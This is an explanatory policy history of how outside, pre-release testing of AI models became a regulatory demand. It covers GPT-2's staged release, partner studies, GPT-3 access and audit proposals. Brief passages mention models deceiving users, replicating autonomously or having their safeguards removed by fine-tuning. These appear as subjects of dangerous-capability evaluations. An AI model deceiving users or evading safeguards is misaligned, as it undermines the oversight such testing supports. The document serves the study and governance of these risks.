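# How testing AI models by outsiders before release became a policy demand, 2019–2023

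## What testing a model before release means

Pre-deployment testing of an AI model means examining what the model can do, and how it can fail, before its developer releases it to users outside the company. The test is an external evaluation if the examiners do not work for the developer. In 2019 no outsider routinely tested a language model before its release. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) had noted in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that machine learning had "no standard stress tests" and no standard format for reporting results. By the end of 2023 a US executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government.

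People used the word "testing" for quite different activities. A week of chatting with a finished product and a month of work on a version without safeguards are both external evaluations, but they support very different conclusions.

### Models, training and release

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. It produces an answer, an essay or working code by adding the likely next piece and repeating the calculation. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips.

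Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant and to make the model decline dangerous requests. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) warn in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford University policy brief, that people can easily remove such safeguards. A model's response to a plain request is therefore a poor guide to what the model can do.

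Release takes two main forms. A developer can publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model. Copies then stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides. Or the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send text to the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer can then watch for abuse, add filters or shut the service off. In that case, customers usually use a system built around a model, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window.

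A model that does one job is fairly easy to check. If it detects smiles in photographs, a tester collects photographs and counts the mistakes. A general-purpose model has no single job to test. In the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) contrast such models with cars. Crash tests work because engineers design them to imitate real accidents, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know all its uses when it finishes building it. The same model can tutor a child in algebra and look for holes in a bank's software, and good results on the first task are no evidence of how it will behave on the second. Developers also update their models often, and an update can change a model's behaviour enough to make earlier test results obsolete.

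### Five questions about any test

The value of a test result depends on who ran the test, when they ran it, what access they had, which harms they tested for, and what consequences the result carried.

The developer's own staff know the model best and have the most computing power to spend on it. They also work for a company that wants to ship. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Academics, specialist non-profits and government institutes are freer to report bad news, but they usually have a fraction of the developer's staff and equipment, and they depend on its goodwill to get in at all. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such tests, which gives them first-hand knowledge and also an interest in wider access.)

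The timing of a test determines what anyone can still do about the result. Before training there is no model to examine, so a reviewer can look only at plans, security arrangements and the record of earlier models. Once training ends, the company's own engineers may start using the model, and outsiders may try to steal it. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use or theft, though it can still delay the launch or lead to stronger safeguards. If the developer has already published the weights, testers can do little more than warn people.

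Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which testers send inputs and read outputs, from gray-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. White-box access extends to the weights and internal calculations. A developer may also share internal documents, let testers fine-tune the model, or supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to decline requests. The helpful-only version matters because a tester who wants to know whether a model can write a computer virus learns almost nothing from a refusal.

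In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and Casper (2026) treat time as a separate dimension of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. They argue that expanding access can reduce false negatives, in which testers miss dangers that are present. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testers at the start of 2026 rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days.

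No test covers every harm, so saying that a model passed its safety tests means little unless the harms are named. A team testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons will not notice that it ranks job applicants unfairly. Mitchell and colleagues focused mainly on unequal error rates between groups of people, while outside testers with privileged access now concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by the model.

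A test may have no consequences, because the developer may be free to ignore the result and keep it secret. In other cases, the developer may have promised to publish the result or may need a regulator's approval before launch. Confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, usually determine who may publish what. Voluntary testing can still have an effect. Brundage and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

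### An invented model

Suppose a company has trained a model, Heron, and plans to offer it through a website in a few weeks. To check whether Heron could help an unskilled person break into computer networks, testers write 200 tasks that each require a working attack on a practice network. The results below are made up.

| What the testers get | Working attacks out of 200 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
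| One week of chat with the finished product | 0 | The safeguards held against these requests in this wording |
| One week with a helpful-only version | 40 | Heron has some of the ability, and the safeguards are what keeps it from users |
| A month with the helpful-only version, plus hacking tools | 90 | The one-week tests understated the ability |
| The same, plus fine-tuning on examples of successful attacks | 120 | If the company published the weights, others could reach at least this level by the same means |

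The zero is the weakest result in the table, though it looks reassuring. Even if the 200 requests were a random sample of what ill-meaning users will type, and each had the same chance *p* of producing a working attack, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which stays above 5 percent for any *p* up to about 1.5 percent. So the testers cannot confidently rule out a success rate of 1 percent, and at that rate a million such requests would yield 10,000 working attacks. Real attackers are more dangerous than a random sample would suggest, because they keep rephrasing until something works and then tell each other.

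The rise from 40 to 90 comes from elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. More effort might have raised the figure again. Such a test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that the worst harm found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do.

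If Heron's own developers had produced the score of 90, readers would have to trust that they tried hard and reported their highest score. If outsiders deliver the score the day before launch, under a contract that forbids them to publish, the score will affect the launch only if the company chooses to act on it. And if the company fine-tunes Heron again after the test, no outsider will have examined the version that the public gets.

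### Benchmarks, red teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Every model is given the same tasks, so benchmarks are useful for comparing models. But the tasks may end up in the training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization, and test conditions can differ a lot from real use.

Red teamers take an attacker's point of view, search for flaws in a structured way and follow up whatever looks promising, rather than working through a fixed list of questions. They can find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but their results depend heavily on their skill and are hard to compare between teams. A red team can consist entirely of the developer's employees. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that organisations developing AI run red teaming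 exercises on their own systems, and separately recommended third-party auditing.

The 200 tasks for Heron are a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Such a test may use benchmark questions, red teamers or both. Standard subjects are weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to obtain resources and run copies of itself without human help. Testers distinguish capability from propensity, which is how often a model does harmful things of its own accord, because a model could be quite capable of deceiving its users but rarely do so.

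A third-party audit covers more than any test of a model. An independent auditor uses non-public information to check the developer's claims or conduct against a standard. Suppose Heron's developer has announced that it tests every model for cyberattack ability before its own staff start using it. Practice attacks on Heron can't confirm that claim, so an auditor would want the dated test records and the logs of internal use, and would probably interview the staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* likens this to accounting, where a company prepares its financial statements and an outside firm verifies them. As of January 2026, the paper reported no known established precedent for outside assessment of AI companies' risk culture or internal processes.

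Guha and colleagues warn in their Stanford brief that an audit may become a rubber stamp where standards are malleable and the audited company pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues concede that verifying a company's claim is worth very little if the claim is only that it thought about safety before launch. Both groups still favour audits, with public oversight of the auditors.

### Model cards and system cards

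The model card is the older way of documenting a model. Mitchell and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, proposed it because errors in commercial systems were repeatedly discovered only after people had started using them. For example, face-recognition products had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

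A model card is a one- or two-page record released with a model. Its nine sections cover topics such as basic details, intended use, data, performance measures, ethical considerations and caveats. The central idea is to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and sex, because a good average can hide a high error rate for older women. The card also lists uses that are out of scope, and one example in the paper warns that a model is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

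The proposal only partly answers the five questions. The developer can write the card alone and withhold proprietary details, and a bad result has no fixed consequence. The format also depends on the model having an intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks.

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards, and it can also cover the filters and tools around the model. Companies use the terms "system card" and "model card" loosely. The results of external evaluations most often become public in system cards, but the level of detail varies widely. Some cards name the testers, while others mention them only in general terms. Unless the testers publish something themselves, readers see only the developer's summary of their findings.

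### Licences and reporting duties

A government can make test results part of a licensing rule or a reporting duty. Under licensing, nobody may build or release a certain kind of model without official permission. The United States licenses vaccines this way: a company must submit its studies and wait for the regulator's decision before selling one. Under a reporting duty, a developer must give the government specified information but needs no permission. The October 2023 order created a duty of this kind. In their law review article, Guha and colleagues describe a licence as authorising something that the law otherwise prohibits, typically after substantial review. They describe registration, the nearest thing in their scheme to a reporting duty, as more of a formality that lets officials monitor an activity and respond when something goes wrong.

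Test results serve different purposes under a licensing rule and a reporting duty. If Heron needed a licence, an official would have to decide whether 90 working attacks out of 200 is too many. That would require a pass mark, an agreed method of testing, and a rule about which updates need a fresh application. Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators can readily write such standards for models with no defined use. A reporting duty needs no pass mark, since the developer only has to send the figure to the government, but by itself it gives officials no power to stop the launch.

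Either rule must also specify which models it covers. One option is a compute threshold, which limits the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A threshold is easy to state, but the Stanford brief objects that developers could train several models below it and combine their outputs, and that smaller models can be dangerous too.

In practice, registration can work as a licence. American pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency approves a registration only after weighing costs and benefits. Voluntary schemes are neither registration nor licensing. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to let the federal government examine new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the order's disclaimer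 that nothing in the testing provisions authorises "mandatory governmental licensing". Developers may decline to take part, which Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as a possible gap in the scheme.

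## GPT-2 in 2019: outside researchers study an unreleased model

OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for a page in passable English, but it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. On familiar subjects like Brexit, OpenAI got a reasonable sample about half the time.

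AI researchers usually published their trained models, as Google had done with its language model BERT a few months earlier. OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 and a technical paper, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. Its examples were misleading news articles, online impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

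### Four sizes in nine months

The February announcement contained no timetable for the larger versions. In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish successively larger versions and use the time between them to study the effects. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's original stance.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
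| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model while OpenAI withheld the more capable ones |
| 4 May | 355 million | The risk of misuse was substantially lower than for the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | The release followed research with partners and others on misuse and benefits |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Publishing the weights would help people detect GPT-2's output and would complete a test case of staged release |

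The last three dates are when the announcements appeared on the discussion site Hacker News, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*. OpenAI initially gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

The factors OpenAI said it had weighed for the May release included how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build and publish an equivalent, what misuse had already appeared, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It gave no weights or cut-off values. OpenAI's reason for the August release is the weakest of its four release reasons, since it amounts to saying that research had taken place.

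### The partnerships

By early May OpenAI was also sharing the two larger versions with outside researchers. In August OpenAI named four institutions that were analysing both the newly public 774 million version and the unreleased full model:

- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2.
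- The University of Oregon developed "bias probes" to analyse bias in the model.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on specialised material, and whether a detector built for one model worked on another.

Outside partners evaluated the full-size GPT-2 before its release, though smaller versions were already public. Those who started in May had six months before the full release, far longer than outside testers usually had at the start of 2026.

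OpenAI drew up a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models and published a generic version so that other organisations could set up similar arrangements with each other. Its later *Early Access Terms* (2024) instead let outside safety researchers use forthcoming models through an API, for safety research only, and allowed OpenAI to review their inputs and the models' outputs.

In May, OpenAI published text generated by all four sizes of GPT-2, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Anyone, including people outside the partnerships, could use it to study the unreleased models' writing or to build a detector, but they couldn't choose the prompts or fine-tune the larger models.

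### What Cornell and Middlebury found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically picked some to show to readers, to imitate how a disinformation operation might work. The 72 percent therefore reflects GPT-2's output after human selection, and unselected output would probably have done worse.

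Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step up more than doubled the parameters, but the first raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19.

CTEC's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the models could generate propaganda for each. Automated detectors had low accuracy on this text, though CTEC found that they could still give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating text by machine. The study was close to what testers now call a dangerous-capability evaluation. It showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but not that any had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. OpenAI's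 summary omits which model sizes CTEC fine-tuned, which matters because anyone could already fine-tune the smaller ones.

In its own work on detection, OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. By November it had a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which it still considered too low for use without human judgment and other evidence. To see why, suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 that people wrote. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 10.

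### What the results could change

In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could plausibly change the plan. The partners therefore had some influence but no veto, and OpenAI never said in advance what credibility score or what level of success at propaganda would stop a release.

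With no pass mark, OpenAI could treat similar evidence as a reason for either caution or release. In August, in the post announcing the release of the 774 million version, it wrote that the 72 percent figure and research on another text generator, Grover, had made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it wrote that Cornell's later scores made it "more inclined to release" the full model, because the gain over the 774 million version seemed low. But comparing each release only with the previous one can obscure a large total increase. OpenAI had published the 774 million version only eleven weeks earlier, and the full model's gain over the 355 million version was 0.84.

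CTEC's results looked like a reason for caution, but OpenAI reported them when it announced the full release. OpenAI had a reasonable defence, since it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, other developers had released larger language models since August, and determined groups could build their own. By then the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. These other reasons for release make it hard to tell how much the partners' work influenced the decision. Cornell's scores, which supported release, are the only partner result that OpenAI publicly tied to its November decision.

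### The dispute over withholding

Many researchers disliked the February decision, and some called it a publicity stunt. VentureBeat reported that they included François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo and let a few of them try the full model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that no researchers he knew of had seen it, The Next Web reported. Headlines about a model too dangerous to release followed. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that OpenAI had partly wanted to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it. OpenAI also said it was concerned about text generators in general and did not know GPT-2 itself to be dangerous.

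The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged OpenAI to give academics the full model, arguing that a short list of possible harms was no substitute for a rigorous risk assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. No maker could fix the public's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for disclosure. The partnerships in May partly met the request for academic access, but only for researchers whom OpenAI accepted. They did not address EFF's wider doubt that one organisation could objectively evaluate the effects of its own work. A later proposal for a staged release board addressed the same problem.

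Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, argued for open science in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Zhang argued that restricting access is the only defence against the first kind, but that the second loses most of its power once people know about it. Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. Zhang added that open models let other scientists check a laboratory's claims, but accepted that a short delay might be justified and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. The Photoshop comparison is weaker for spam and abusive posts, where the harm comes partly from volume and doesn't depend on readers believing a human wrote the text.

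Other critics were less certain. Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai presented a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but did not say that OpenAI should have released the model. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argued that the field needed norms for restricting some publications, like those in nuclear physics and synthetic biology. Hagendorff also saw a weakness in partial release, because free websites were letting people with no technical skill generate text from smaller models while laboratories held back their largest ones.

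The most practical objection was that others could rebuild the model. OpenAI had conceded this in February and hoped only to limit how many groups did so at first, to allow time for discussion. Connor Leahy, a student, trained a model of the same size in about a week on rented hardware, but it was much weaker. On three standard tests of how well a model predicts real text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. Leahy wrote in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that the flaws looked easy to fix, and decided against releasing the model, partly because others might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one.

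After OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5 billion parameter model in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate. The dataset they built for the project found new users once chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

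OpenAI knew of no public model of that size when it reviewed the policy in August, so withholding had delayed public access to one by about six months. In that time, more than five groups told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also adopted staged release. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), thought at the time that the policy did little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

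The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it had expected very powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left the company, replied that this assumption had played no part. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported that Brundage feared OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify delay. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the motive, since it listed ordinary harms such as spam and fake news. Brundage also described the release as incremental, with lessons shared at each step. That description fits the months after May 2019 better than February.

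Staged release by model size did not catch on. According to The Decoder, developers generally added safeguards and then released their models. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026) noted that the next model a major developer withheld from the public as too dangerous was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in April 2026. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who all co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, are among Anthropic's founders. This time outsiders had measured a severe capability before any public release. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic released a public version with safeguards later in 2026.

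### GPT-3 goes to customers and scholars together

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API, at first in a private trial. Unlike with GPT-2, it did not publish the weights, and it kept to this approach for years. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April that OpenAI was planning its first language model with public weights since GPT-2.

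Outside scholars studying bias in GPT-3 got access alongside developers building commercial products on it. Their findings could still lead to better safeguards, but they came too late to affect the decision to open the service. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that it had at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It also found that existing tests of bias and toxicity were a poor match for real use. Some measured only gender bias about occupations, for example, or used multiple-choice questions for a model that generates text.

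Two of the four GPT-2 partnerships had concentrated on disinformation and extremist propaganda, and OpenAI kept a similar focus with GPT-3. It limited the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A trial later showed that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. By 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. These cases don't prove that the original worry was wrong, because a careful influence operation would be harder to spot than spam. In 2022 OpenAI moved outside testing ahead of access, having experts examine its image generator DALL·E 2 before the first release.

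## Proposals for outside audits of AI developers, 2019–2022

OpenAI chose its GPT-2 partners, set the terms of their access and decided what to do about their findings. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups of researchers, some at OpenAI, wrote proposals that would have strengthened outsiders' position. Most concerned audits of a developer's claims and conduct, and only one, from Stanford University, tied the audits to the staged release of a model.

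### Claims that outsiders cannot check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020) grew out of a workshop that some of its 59 authors held in April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that people can weigh against evidence. For example, a developer would say "we tested this model for racial bias before release" instead of "we put people first".

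The evidence for a claim like that is often confidential. Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, but the same reasons give them an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An auditor could see the confidential material and tell the public whether the claim was true. The authors suggested checking how well a system protected privacy, how the developer had tested it for safety and security, and where the data and labour behind it had come from. They described four forms that auditing could take:

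- An independent body could audit developers, with government backing to police and punish them.
- Government agencies could do all the auditing.
- One or more private expert organisations could do it.
- A company could audit itself and publish some or all of the results.

Only the description of the independent body mentioned sanctions, and a company that audits itself needs no outsider. The paper also left open whether the audited companies, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers should pay. It recommended only that a coalition of interested parties create a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. That was reasonable when nobody had established techniques for auditing AI systems, but it gave governments little they could turn into a rule.

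Brundage and colleagues treated red teaming separately because it was meant to find flaws the developer had not thought of and so had made no claims about. They expected red teams to consist mainly of a developer's own staff, though they also hoped for a professional community that would share methods across companies. An outside auditor might then assess how well a company had red-teamed its model, without necessarily attacking the model. The pre-release tests of 2022 and 2023 combined the two roles by having outsiders attack the models.

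The report proposed one way for any outsider to look for flaws directly. Software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report security holes, and the report suggested that AI developers try the same for bias and safety problems. Because such a scheme gives the finder no special access, it works best on systems already in use.

### A market for private regulators

As one possible way to fund audits and connect them to government policy, the 2020 report cited an idea called a regulatory market. Its inventors were Jack Clark of OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, who also worked with OpenAI. Both were among the report's 59 authors. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argued that governments lacked the speed, money and technical staff to regulate AI by themselves. Self-regulation was no answer either, because it left companies with no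 formal accountability to the public. Their scheme has five steps:

1. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, but not the method of achieving it.
2. Private organisations develop methods and apply to the government for a licence to act as regulators.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, though it can choose which one and switch later.
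4. The regulator monitors its clients and can demand changes or impose fines.
5. The government checks whether the regulator is achieving the outcome, and can suspend or revoke its licence if not.

Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, AI companies would pay private regulators to oversee them, and a bad result could have consequences for both the company and its regulator. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, since the government would hold them all to the same outcome. Clark and Hadfield imagined that OpenAI's safety and policy team might leave to become a start-up in this market. They also thought a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand AI companies.

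"Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" (2019) acknowledged that its scheme of competing private regulators could fail. If only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, there may not be enough business to support several regulators. This is a serious problem for the largest language models, which few organisations can afford to train. Regulators might also win clients by quietly helping them cheat, and only a capable government would notice.

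The outcome is also hard to measure. Cars on the road have an accident rate, but a general-purpose model has no such record before release, so the government would need to use a test instead. One of the paper's examples comes close to such a test. For drones with facial recognition, officials might try to break into the software to see whether a regulator's procedures had made it secure.

*Regulatory Markets* described the same three-way arrangement in almost the same words in April 2023. Policymakers could read about a fairly detailed scheme of licences and outside checks just as the debate over licensing AI developers began, and tests of language models had not influenced that scheme.

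### Who gets early access

In December 2021, twelve of the 2020 report's 59 authors updated it in the journal *Science*. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield et al., 2021) said that audits could build trust only if failing one had "meaningful consequences". It did not say what these should be, and it noted only that audits could be funded in several ways.

The paper moved red teaming closer to external evaluation by suggesting that an independent third party could carry it out, because rival companies that pool information about their systems may break antitrust rules. It also noted that the European Union's proposed AI regulation already provided for third-party auditors. Outside audits were therefore part of a major government text by 2021, well before the tests of GPT-4.

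*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021, later revised) came from a Stanford research centre that studies foundation models, its name for large models that people adapt to many uses. The report started from GPT-2, noting that OpenAI's testing had exposed some of the model's abilities and limits "but by no means all". It questioned whether the few teams able to build such models, however careful, could think of every use or every way to probe for weaknesses. It therefore proposed having many auditors from different disciplines and parts of society. Developers or intermediaries could give them access to models through an API, along with the training data and gradients, which are calculations that show how small changes inside a model would affect its output.

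The paper recommended audits during a staged release for models that companies would never publish. It also suggested that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should decide who got early access. A developer that chooses its own testers can favour friendly ones, or appear to.

The board was also meant to address testers' fear that they would lose access to future models if they published bad findings. Early access brings publications and influence, so testers may soften their findings even if the company never threatens them. Readers of a mild report then cannot tell whether the model was safe or the testers were protecting their access. The Stanford authors described this as a perceived risk and cited no tester who had lost access.

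Having the board choose the testers would have removed one source of pressure, but the proposal gave the board no power to stop a release and named no source of funding for it. If the developer still controlled how long testers had, which version they saw and what they could publish, it could limit the damage from a critical report. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) returned to the worry about favouritism, urging governments to consider mandatory audits so that developers could not admit only the auditors they liked.

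### Audits without an invitation

Other researchers tested products already on sale, without waiting for companies to give them access. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. The software's error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. They also found that two standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other).

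This was an external evaluation of released products, but not a conventional third-party audit, because nobody had commissioned it. It still had more visible effects than many official audits. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) credited outside investigators of AI systems with prompting voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and product redesigns.

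*Gender Shades* also exposed a gap in government testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested face-recognition software, but before 2019 it did not measure differences between demographic groups. It later found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Raji and colleagues argued that audits done at a company's invitation were weaker, and gave examples from companies that sell hiring software. HireVue commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and handled the publicity. The auditor reviewed documents about only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another company, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. Raji and colleagues argued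 that if a company selects and pays the auditor, sets the limits of the audit and faces few obligations afterwards, the audit may be no better than one the company does itself.

Evidence from other industries supports the concern that auditors may favour the companies that pay them. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to avoid stations that fail cars. A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Replacing auditors regularly has a drawback, however, because new auditors need time to learn how a company works. None of these studies concerned AI, but an AI tester who wants another contract has a similar reason to please the client.

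Uninvited auditors have a different weakness, lack of access. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system, and Instagram threatened a German group with legal action. Raji and colleagues called poor access the most significant vulnerability of AI auditing. Outsiders can test a product on sale without the company's consent, but before release a model exists only on the company's servers, so they can test it only if the company invites them or the law requires it to give them access.

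Raji and colleagues proposed a system that would keep auditors independent while giving them access:

- A national database of reported incidents would help to decide which systems to audit.
- An oversight board would set standards, vet auditors and discipline those who broke the rules.
- The board or a regulator would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay for the work.
- Auditors would submit every report to a registry, which would make at least a summary available.

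Companies could protect their secrets by letting auditors query a model through a controlled interface, an approach NIST already used in its face-recognition tests. Regulators could use the results to impose penalties, and the public record would give companies a commercial reason to fix problems. The proposal deliberately left open whether legislation, existing regulators or the industry itself should create the system. Without legislation, however, it is hard to see what would force an unwilling developer to take part.

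### Models from other industries

All these proposals borrowed from industries where outside checks were already common. Officials could have borrowed from the same industries directly for the 2023 proposals, without any experience of testing AI.

| Source | Main comparisons | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Finance, air travel, computer security | Trust needs outside checks as well as promises |
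| Clark and Hadfield | Credit ratings, aircraft, medical devices, British legal services | Private regulators need strong public supervision |
| Avin and colleagues | Computer security and other safety-critical industries | Rewards and shared standards can bring in outside experts |
| *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* | Medical research ethics, drug regulation, food labels | AI lacks the professional rules and institutions of medicine |
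| Raji and colleagues | Thirteen audit schemes, from company accounts to nursing homes | An audit's design determines whether it works |

Raji and colleagues modelled their oversight board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the energy company Enron, whose auditor also sold it consulting services, had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Clark and Hadfield drew a warning from the agencies that rate the safety of bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the bonds' issuers instead. US regulations came to depend on the ratings even though the government hardly supervised the agencies. In the 2008 financial crisis, whole classes of top-rated securities fell to junk status almost overnight.

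Clark and Hadfield examined the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing select and manage the employees who checked its aircraft on the government's behalf. A government inquiry into this kind of delegation found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing personnel, had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. The crashes support the case for independent checks, but they also show that impressive safety rules can hide how little checking takes place.

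The medical comparisons were more encouraging. Under one scheme, a medical device manufacturer can hire a single approved auditor, whose report regulators in five countries accept. Those governments audit the auditors. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield admitted that it was too early to know whether the scheme made devices safer, and manufacturers may have joined only because it was convenient.

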